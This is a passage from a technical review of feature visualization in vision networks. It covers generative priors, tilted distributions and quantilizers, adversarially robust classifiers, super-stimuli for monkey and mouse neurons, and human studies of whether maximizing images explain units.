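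To test whether the pictures depended on quirks of one network, Fel and colleagues made them with FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and ran other classifiers on them. ConvNext gave the intended label to 96% of the MACO pictures and 52% of those made with the older method. For VGG16 the figures were 64% and 30%. Adversarial examples also carry over between networks, so agreement between classifiers doesn't prove that a picture shows the class. Fel and colleagues also measured how closely the pictures resembled real photographs of the class, and the MACO pictures were closer.

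In their measurements, the more natural-looking pictures had lower activations. MACO pictures reached an average logit of 5.1. Without the crops, the noise, and a step that fades out unimportant areas, the logit rose to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs. The older method showed the same pattern, reaching 3.2 with random transformations and 12.4 without them.

### From parts to whole objects

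These constraints govern neighboring pixels or the overall mix of frequencies, not how the parts of an object fit together. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" that contain many pieces of pepper but no whole one. As in the fooling images of 2014, each extra piece raises the score, and a search that changes pixels one by one can add pieces of pepper more easily than assemble a whole one.

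*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, produced far fewer duplicate fragments by working outward from the center of the image. Its five-phase search biased changes toward the center and smoothed the image after every update. By the end of the third phase, the image often contained a single centered object, which the later phases sharpened. Some searches started from the average of a group of similar photographs. Such methods have many settings to tune, and the results still looked clearly artificial.

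Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, handed the job of composing the image to another network. A generator takes a short list of numbers, called a code, and turns it into a picture. Theirs had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations of a late layer of CaffeNet. Its training rewarded images that matched the original photograph, that produced similar activity in CaffeNet, and that a further network could not tell from real photographs. The search then looked for the best code $z$:

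$$z^* = \arg\max_z\,[\,a(G(z)) - \lambda\|z\|\,]$$

Here $G(z)$ is the generator's image and $\|z\|$ is the size of the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed while backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. The search can return only images the generator can produce, and because one number in the code affects many pixels, the parts of an image change together. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

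The generator's pictures were nearly photographic, each showing a single, centered object such as a table lamp or a lipstick. In 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had taken the repetition in their fooling images as a sign that classifiers learn only distinctive parts. The new pictures suggested that CaffeNet's class outputs also respond to the arrangement of whole objects, and that searching pixel by pixel had hidden this. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited a unit and how recognizable it was. They chose their settings by looking at the pictures rather than by measuring activation.

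### Sampling instead of climbing

The generator's pictures lacked variety. Searches from different starting codes tended to arrive at the same composition, such as a close-up of one thistle-like flower against green leaves for the class "cardoon". Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for a single best image with random draws from a distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image $x$ given a class $c$ is

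$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is how probable the image is in the first place, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the class. Their procedure draws from this distribution by repeating a step with three parts:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \varepsilon_2 \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) + \text{noise}$$

The $\varepsilon_1$ term moves the image toward more typical images, the $\varepsilon_2$ term moves it toward images the classifier assigns to the class, and the noise keeps the results varied. Earlier methods are special cases. A search with no regularizer has $\varepsilon_1 = 0$ and no noise, which treats all images as equally likely. Penalizing squared pixel values is equivalent to assuming that pixels follow a bell curve around average gray. In general, $\lambda R(x)$ corresponds to $-\log p(x)$, so choosing a regularizer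 means making an assumption about which images are typical.

Nobody can write down $p(x)$ for photographs, but the procedure needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input, supplies an estimate. If $D(x)$ is the cleaned-up version of $x$ and the training noise had variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{D(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

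For a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the best denoiser turns 2 into 1.9802. The formula then gives −1.98, and the true gradient is −2.

The procedure worked poorly when applied directly to pixels, because the denoiser modeled photographs badly and the images changed slowly from step to step. Nguyen and colleagues got their best results by running it on the generator's codes, which produced varied and sometimes nearly photographic images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For a hidden neuron that other researchers had labeled a face detector, the method produced human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house.

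The prior, a generator trained on photographs, made fooling images rarer but did not eliminate them. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network and searched for images to match a given sentence, many results were reasonable, including red and blue cars on request. Others were unrecognizable, but the captioning network still gave them a high score.

Diffusion models, now a standard way to generate images, extend the denoising idea. They start from pure noise and remove it over many small steps, following an estimate of $\nabla \log p$ at each noise level. Classifier guidance, introduced in 2021, adds to each step the gradient of a classifier's log probability for the wanted class, multiplied by a guidance scale $s$. This aims to sample images from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^s$. With $s = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and a larger $s$ favors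 images that the classifier scores higher but reduces variety.

### The closest distribution with a required score

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended this reasoning to any unit. They looked for the distribution $q$ that has an average activation of at least $m$ and otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical:

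$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The solution is $p$ with each image's probability multiplied by an exponential of its activation, known as an exponentially tilted distribution:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\exp(\beta a(x))}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_x p(x)\exp(\beta a(x))$$

The number $\beta$, which is zero or larger, rises with the required average $m$, and $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the solution, rewrite the divergence of any candidate $q$ as

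$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[a] - \log Z(\beta)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q[a]$ is the average activation under $q$, which must be at least $m$. The first term is never negative, so no candidate can get below $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. If $\beta$ makes the average under $q_\beta$ exactly $m$, then $q_\beta$ is the only distribution that reaches this lower bound. Classifier guidance is the case where $a(x)$ is the log probability of a class and $\beta$ is the guidance scale.

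In a hypothetical example, $p$ contains three groups of images. Typical images make up about 90% of $p$ and score 1, excellent examples of the concept make up about 10% and score 3, and adversarial images have a probability of one in a million and score 20. At $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are $0.9e^{0.5} = 1.48$ for typical images, $0.1e^{1.5} = 0.45$ for excellent ones and $0.000001e^{10} = 0.022$ for adversarial ones. Dividing each weight by their sum gives that group's share.

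| $\beta$ | Typical | Excellent | Adversarial | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 23% | 1.1% | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 47% | 21% | 31% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99% | 19.8 |

Mild optimization more than doubles the excellent share, while the adversarial share stays near 1%. Doubling the pressure from there makes almost all the images adversarial. The excellent share never gets above about 25%, because a group's share grows only while its score is above the current average. Once the average passes 3, more pressure reduces the excellent share. Without the adversarial group, $\beta = 3$ would make 98% of the images excellent.

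The quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. With a fraction of 10%, it picks an excellent image nearly every time and an adversarial one about once in 100,000 picks. It never multiplies an image's probability by more than 10, whereas the tilted distribution at $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the probability of each adversarial image by about 11,000. When both have an average score of about 3, the tilted distribution is closer to $p$, with a KL divergence of 0.9 against the quantilizer's 2.3. But about 8% of the tilted distribution's images are adversarial, so staying close to natural images on average does not guard against rare extremes.

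Zhou and colleagues prefer tilting to a cutoff because they want to explain units. A cutoff tends to select images that barely pass it, so changing it slightly can replace many of the examples and suggest a different meaning. Someone who planned to act on the highest-scoring option would have more reason to prefer the cutoff.

The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the accuracy of $p$ in its far tail. If the adversarial images had a probability of one in a trillion instead of one in a million, their share at $\beta = 1$ would be 0.01% instead of 99%. A million photographs are too few to tell these two cases apart. Anyone who used a learned model of ordinary outcomes to restrain the maximization of a value feature would face the same difficulty.

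To draw images from the tilted distribution, Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model as $p$. At every denoising step, the method estimates the finished image, computes how strongly that image excites the unit, and nudges the process toward a higher activation. They tested it on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. The units came from a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a layer's activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Across 100 units, with activations at similar levels, four human raters scored the clarity of the new method's images at 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO's. The new method also scored higher on an automatic measure of image quality. It takes longer and needs more memory, because each image requires a full run of the diffusion model.

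Zhou and colleagues also argue that searching for one best image is misleading even with a good prior, because the most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample. For example, under the bell curve that corresponds to a penalty on squared pixel values, the most probable image is plain gray, but nearly every random sample is static. The best image under a prior can therefore be a super-stimulus, an artificial input that excites the unit more than any natural example does, without being representative of anything.

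### A picture of the network or of the prior

A stronger prior gives more realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it also makes it less clear what came from the network and what came from the prior. This matters because much of the reason to optimize an image is to learn what the network itself responds to. If a photograph of a lawn mower excites a unit, the unit could be responding to the mower or to the grass. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a synthesized image also contains grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. That inference is strong when the regularizer contains no information about grass, but weaker with a generator trained on photographs, since mowers in photographs usually stand on grass.

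To test for this directly, they trained three copies of CaffeNet, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and the same 1,000 classes with altered images. They cut each altered image into quarters and shuffled them for the first copy, swapped the color channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. Although the generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, its pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colors and washed-out detail, while its pictures for the ordinary classes looked normal.

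Nguyen and colleagues also tested why the pictures for some classes, such as "school bus", did not show a whole object. Only 2% of the training images in that class showed the bus in a standard full view. When they moved those images into a separate class and retrained the network, the picture for the new class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows. The original picture had therefore lacked this structure because of the training data, not because of a weakness in the generator.

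These are good reasons to think that the generator's pictures carry information about the network. But the altered images were still fairly close to photographs, so the tests are weak evidence about units that respond to something the generator can't draw. Picture quality also fell as the network under study became less like CaffeNet, which had supplied the generator's codes. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, a much deeper network. The generator may suit networks like CaffeNet best, or the gradient may degrade as it passes through more layers. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

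A prior can also make a network's mistake easier to find. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe using the generator to search for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The highest-scoring images showed trees and branches but no birds. When the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still described a bird. The generator kept the images plausible, but a natural-looking image doesn't necessarily contain the concept.

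The extra objective that makes images easier to interpret can also change what they show. Zhou and colleagues generated four images that activated one unit about equally (16.1 to 17.7), varying how strongly they optimized each one to match a text description. The images differed greatly, so the unit's activation alone did not determine what they showed.

The starting image has a similar influence. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied the older constraints of total variation, random transformations and high-frequency filtering to units inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. Every search still collapsed into noise unless it began from a meaningful image, which they made by steering the generator along the unit's direction. Several of the pictures were clear, including human figures and diagonal brush strokes. The diagonal unit's activation reached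 10.6, compared with at most 3 or 4 on ordinary images, so a recognizable picture can still push a unit far outside its normal range. In one case, though, the search produced little more than a copy of its starting image.

Restricting the search to natural-looking images also removes evidence. Fel and colleagues note that an image may need to differ statistically from photographs to reveal a spurious feature the network relies on. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can miss patterns that matter to the model but do not occur in nature.

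## Robust classifiers and biological neurons as targets, 2019 to 2026

Limiting the search made the images recognizable but didn't explain why an unlimited search produces static. Maximizing any learned detector might produce nonsense, or the problem might come from the way classifiers are ordinarily trained. From 2019, researchers tested these possibilities by maximizing the outputs of classifiers trained differently or the responses of neurons in living animals.

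### Patterns that people cannot see

The linear account explains how many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in a score, but not whether the pattern in those changes means anything. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class they had chosen, say cat. They then put the altered photograph in a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the new set looks mislabeled, because only an almost invisible change connects each image to its label. The researchers trained new classifiers on such sets and tested them on normal photographs with correct labels.

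| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, every class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10's ten classes. In a reply to the paper, Gabriel Goh found that some visible information leaks into the randomly labeled set and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the accuracy in the last row. If every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what the animals look like will get normal photographs wrong, but these classifiers got many of them right. The invisible patterns must therefore be real regularities in photographs that help to tell cats from dogs, even though people don't use them.

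Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

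A two-pixel example shows how a useful but fragile feature spoils a maximized image. Suppose the first pixel averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Within each class, the pixels are independent and normally distributed. Either pixel alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and the best classifier, which uses the score $x_1 + 10x_2$, is right 92% of the time. The second pixel gets ten times the weight because it varies so little. Gradient ascent on this score therefore changes the second pixel ten times as fast as the first, even though the classes differ ten times as much in the first.

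If an adversary can change each pixel by up to 0.2, the accuracy of the best classifier falls from 92% to 44%, while that of a classifier that uses only the first pixel falls from 84% to 79%. Gradient ascent on the one-pixel classifier changes only the first pixel, which is where the classes visibly differ. For classes with bell-shaped distributions like these, Ilyas and colleagues proved that robust training brings the gradient closer to the direction between the class averages, at least in the worst case.

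Some adversarial examples, however, use no regularity of the data. Preetum Nakkiran constructed such examples, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. A maximized image that looks like noise could contain both these bugs and useful patterns, and a viewer couldn't tell them apart. Regularizers hide the useful patterns that people can't see, but the classifier still relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation can be both faithful and understandable only if training prevents that reliance.

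### Gradient ascent on a robust classifier

Robust training does this by replacing the usual average loss with a worst case:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $L_\theta$ is the loss, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. For each training image, a few gradient steps find a change that increases the loss, and after each step the procedure pulls the change back inside the limit. Training then updates the weights on the altered image with its correct label.

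In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a standard ResNet-50 in this way and maximized its class scores without blurring, random shifts or a generator. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of its photographs and drew a random starting image from it. They then used gradient steps to raise the class score while keeping the image within a set distance of the start. The results were varied, recognizable pictures, and the paper shows randomly selected ones rather than the best.

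The starting images carry some information about each class, mostly its typical colors, and the distance limit also constrains the result. But the method also turned hand-drawn sketches into realistic animals and photographs of one class into something resembling another. Invisible changes to an image are enough to change an ordinary classifier's prediction, so the realistic results are due mainly to the robust network. Maximizing a single unit inside the robust classifier in a chosen region added grass there, and maximizing another added sky.

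Two measures of image quality gave conflicting results for the robust classifier's pictures. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier's predictions for the images are confident and varied. The pictures scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and below the 332 of real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated images with real ones statistically, and lower is better. On this measure the pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures, though recognizable, are in effect adversarial examples that also fool the classifier used to compute the Inception Score, which inflates the score.

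Robust training also leaves some wrong concepts in place. One robust classifier, trained only to separate horses from zebras, produced poor image translations between the two, and the team attributes this kind of failure to classifiers that rely on the background instead of the animal. Small changes to an image cannot remove a feature as large and visible as a savanna, so robust training does not discourage classifiers from using it.

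### What robust training costs and covers

The robust ResNet-50 classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 60% for the classifier that Simonyan and colleagues maximized in 2013. The robust network was still the better target for maximization, because the 2013 classifier yields static.

Robust training still commonly reduced accuracy on normal images in 2025, according to *Ignition Phase* (2025). Training against smaller changes to the images makes the drop smaller. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier that keeps a high accuracy while its gradients still have visible structure. In principle, robustness need not reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial dataset on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. Robust classifiers generally need larger networks,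 as the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, because a boundary that keeps every image's whole neighborhood on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images.

The protection covers the set $\Delta$ of changes used in training, usually every change below some size, and partly extends beyond it. The essay describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained classifiers against changes of size 1, 3 or 10, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. They then searched for changes of up to size 30 that would alter the classifiers' answers. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, while random changes of size 30 had no effect on them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reviews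 experiments with images designed to fool ordinary networks, in which participants guessed the label a computer would give such an image much better than chance.

Other attacks remain possible, including some that use second derivatives or no gradients. Robust training also needs a correct label for every altered input. Image researchers reuse the original label, assuming that a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this assumption fails when the input is a whole situation and the label is how good it is, since a small change can matter a great deal. Asking people for each label would be slow, and there may be adversarial examples that fool people too.

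### Natural images from an ordinary network

If ordinary networks were simply bad at representing what things look like, only retraining could help. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained natural-looking pictures from CLIP, the model that scores how well an image matches a caption, without any robust training or any training in generating images. They wrote the image as a sum of pictures at many resolutions:

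$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is a color picture of $r$ by $r$ pixels, with $r$ from 1 to 224. The resizing step stretches each picture to full size, and the tanh function keeps pixel values in range. The search adjusts all the pictures at once to improve the match with a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

The 224-by-224 picture alone could produce any image, so adding the smaller pictures, like rescaling the waves in *Feature Visualization*, changes only which images the search reaches first. Ignoring the tanh, the gradient for each color of $P_1$'s single pixel is the sum of that color's gradients over all 50,176 pixels of the full image. That sum is about 50 if each gradient is 0.001, but zero if the gradients alternate between 0.001 and −0.001 in a checkerboard. Broad shapes therefore form long before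 fine texture, and the search stops after 100 steps.

In Fort and Whitaker's comparison, a search over plain pixels produced noise. Adding random shifts, pixel noise and two more CLIP models produced some structure, and adding the multiple resolutions produced coherent pictures. The volcanoes had plumes that fit the landscape, and night scenes of Cambridge had plausible buildings and lighting. The method also recovered much of an image's layout and style from only the 512 numbers CLIP uses to summarize it. A preference for broad shapes contains no information about volcanoes, so that information must come from CLIP.

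Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks trained only to recognize things contain much more knowledge of how to generate them than researchers had assumed. Their evidence is mostly example pictures, but results from other networks also support the conclusion. Zhu and Cangelosi searched over waves in four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and all four produced red-and-black spotted patterns for "ladybug". Fort and Whitaker report that quality varies between runs, that some CLIP models made very poor generators for no obvious reason, and that no complete theory explains why the method avoids noise.

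CLIP has learned to recognize volcanoes, but that does not guarantee that a picture of a volcano is its highest-scoring input. Noisy images still match the caption almost perfectly, and this search just reaches a recognizable picture first. CLIP also responds to writing, so the search tended to spell out the caption inside the picture. To keep text out, Fort and Whitaker had to subtract a fraction of the score for "Optical Character Recognition", and in many pictures they also subtracted a fraction of the score for "multiple exposure" to prevent stacked copies. They could add these corrections because the problems were visible in the pictures.

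### Recorded neurons

Experimenters can also maximize the firing rate of a neuron in an animal's brain by changing what the animal sees. They can't run backpropagation through a brain, so they must search for the best stimulus by trial and error or use a model of the neuron.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a region that responds to complex objects such as faces, and searched by trial and error for images that excited them. Each experiment began with 40 gray textures from an image generator, the kind of learned prior that had produced near-photographic pictures for CaffeNet. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second. The algorithm then kept the ten images that drove the neuron most strongly, added 30 new ones made by mutation and recombination,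 and repeated the cycle for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

In 25 of 46 experiments, the strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to the comparison pictures, which included faces, body parts and places. The synthetic image drew the stronger response in 24 of those 25. In another case, the team compared synthetic images with 2,550 natural ones, and photographs of a familiar animal-care worker in a mask and gown drew a stronger response than the synthetic images by four spikes a second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum rate.

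The winning images were far from lifelike but did not look like static. For one neuron, the search repeatedly produced a brown object topped by a smaller round, pinkish region with dark spots. Among the natural images, that neuron responded best to the heads and torsos of monkeys. Searches at other sites produced a black dot on a tan background, a set of straight-edged shapes, or something resembling the masked worker. As with CaffeNet, the search could return only images the generator can draw, so neurons might also respond strongly to something like static that it cannot draw.

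Ponce and colleagues also ran the same procedure on artificial units in CaffeNet. For most of the units they tested, it produced images that activated the unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs, by a factor of about 1.4 for the "honeycomb" output. The same search therefore finds super-stimuli for both brains and artificial networks. Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron's response reflects an image's position along an axis that distinguishes things in the world, and that the best images lie further along that axis than anything the animal would normally meet. If so, the exaggeration would result from maximizing itself, whatever the network. When the team moved, resized or rotated the pictures, a neuron's ranking of natural images held up better than its ranking of synthetic ones.

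Walker, Sinz and colleagues, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to find the image that should excite each neuron most, and showed it to the same mouse. According to their preprint, *Inception in visual cortex*, these images excited their target neurons significantly more than control images did. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that the best image for some neurons was a checkerboard or a sharp corner, although textbooks describe neurons in this area as detectors of simple edges.

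*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes sets of varied images that all strongly excite the same mouse neuron, so a single best image shows only part of what excites it. Control images made by changing the best image in random directions were closer to it in pixel terms than the varied images were, but they drove the neurons only 55% as strongly.

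Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) also used a model to design images, in their case for area V4 of the macaque, midway along the visual pathway. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, they built a predictor for each recording site from the internal activity of AlexNet. They then synthesized pixel patterns to "stretch" a site's activity, or drive it as high as possible. Later researchers cite the results as a standard example of super-stimuli. Images designed on AlexNet can drive a monkey's neurons, which is good evidence that networks and brains share some of what the search finds.

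A recorded neuron need not represent a concept with a name. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) notes that a single visual neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The image that most strongly activates such a neuron may therefore look strange and still accurately show what the neuron responds to.

### Predicted brain responses

Newer work often replaces the brain with a model of it. TRIBE v2, from Meta, predicts functional MRI activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the human brain. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) ran gradient ascent through this model and the video network that supplies its input. They maximized the predicted activity of one region minus the average elsewhere, using coarse grayscale images and a mild penalty on wave strength but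 no generator. Their results describe TRIBE v2, since they did not scan anyone.

Their images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, contained eyes, noses and jaw outlines in all five runs. The predicted activity, on a scale where zero is the region's average, was:

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | +0.039 |
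| Photograph of a face | +0.080 |
| Optimized image | +0.339 |

The region's predicted response to the optimized image was about four times its predicted response to the photograph, or 3.6 times when measured from the noise level instead of zero. Comparing against a single photograph gives much weaker evidence for a super-stimulus than comparing against 1.4 million, and another portrait might have scored higher. But the predicted gap is large, and the optimized image still contains a face.

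Allowing color raised the score only slightly, to 0.343, but added pink and teal tints and fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent regard the texture as adversarial and prefer the grayscale figure as more faithful. The highest-scoring run was not clearly the most face-like, and they recommend choosing examples by eye. Still images optimized for a motion area contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Images optimized for a region that responds to scenes contained only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret.

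It is unknown whether real face areas would respond four times as strongly to the optimized image. A brain could share TRIBE v2's exaggerated preference, or the image could exploit errors in the model's predictions. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of test that would distinguish these possibilities in *NeuroVolve*. They optimized images on predicted responses, including images meant to change activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and showed these to new participants in a scanner. The measured activity was consistent with the predictions. However, their images came from a diffusion model, which keeps pictures close to natural ones, where a model of the brain is most likely to be right.

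## Whether a maximizing image shows what a unit detects, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have long treated maximizing images, such as the dumbbells with arms in *Inceptionism*, as evidence of what a network has learned. This assumes that the input that activates a unit most is a good guide to how the unit responds to other inputs.

When a search for the image that maximizes a dog unit returns static, it matters whether that image shows what the unit detects. The network may have a poor concept of a dog, in which case its answers on ordinary photographs are suspect too. Or the concept may be sound for photographs, and the search may have moved beyond them. The static is then a problem for people who maximize the unit, but not for people who only use it to sort photographs.

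### Guessing which photograph excites a unit

If a maximized image shows what a unit detects, a person who studies the image should be able to predict how the unit responds to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1) in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs in each trial and had to pick the one that excited the channel strongly. As a guide, they saw reference images for both extremes of the channel's response. These were either synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues or the photographs that excited the channel most and least.

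Ten people took part in the main experiment. Synthetic images raised their accuracy from near chance (50%) to 82%, while photographs raised it to 92%. Participants also felt more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a follow-up with 23 people, specialists in these networks did no better than laypeople. Photographs also helped more than synthetic images on channels that the researchers had picked for their clear synthetic images.

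The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test, since people mostly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. That is true for someone who wants to understand a classifier, but the test doesn't cover what a unit does on inputs that only a search would find. They also drew the test images from the two ends of each channel's range to make the task as easy as possible, so 82% is close to an upper limit.

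Synthetic images might still be better at isolating causes, as Nguyen and colleagues argued with their example of the lawn mower and the grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim on 323 online workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, then covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

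| Task | No references | Synthetic references | Photographs as references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the exciting photograph, 10 people | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Same task, 23 people, nine references from each extreme | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Same task, 23 people, a single reference | not tested | 65% | 73% |
| Pick the copy that still excites the channel, 323 people | 60% | 68% | 66–67% |

In the covering task, the kind of reference made no significant difference, so the test gave no evidence that synthetic images are better at isolating causes. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online workers. A person who ignored the references and always chose the copy with the main object in view would have been right 63% of the time. The squares had a fixed size and couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, which limited how much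 any reference could help.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the photograph-picking task to nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network, with scores of around 80% for photographs. Synthetic images helped substantially more for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, as expected since robust classifiers yield recognizable pictures, but photographs were still far more helpful. The newest networks tested, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, were harder to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

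A confusing maximized image is weak evidence that the unit's behavior on photographs is confusing too. Using the same data, Zimmermann and colleagues found a moderate correlation in a few of the networks between how confusing a unit's synthetic images were and how confusing its top photographs were, but they found no general trend.

### Different paths to the same score

Two images can produce the same high class logit through very different activity in the many layers before it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in an ordinary Inception-V1. They maximized class outputs with the recipe of Olah and colleagues, then compared the activity these images produced in every layer with the activity that photographs of the same class produced. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the same neurons are the most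 active for both images.

They scaled similarity so that 1 is the typical value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the maximized images scored roughly 0. In many of these layers, a maximized "cat" was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, but Olah and colleagues had found units for object parts in the middle layers, and a good picture of a cat should activate the units for cat parts.

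A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might fail this check, so Geirhos and colleagues tried two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which has new pictures of ImageNet's classes, and NINCO, which contains only objects from outside those classes. Two photographs of the same kind of object in these collections still produced much more similar activity than a maximized image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. Either unusualness is not the cause, or maximized images are much more unusual than NINCO's photographs. The researchers suggest that the separate paths may explain why people learn less from synthetic images. Their comparison covered ten classes in one network, so other networks may behave differently.

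A search can stay on the natural paths if something holds it there. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph $x_0$ and solves

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[\,a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0))\|\,]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, and each step of the search averages over 16 of them. The list $h$ is the activity of an early layer, so the penalty keeps the network's early processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph. Measuring closeness in pixels instead produced faint patterns spread over the whole image, and measuring it in a late layer distorted the images.

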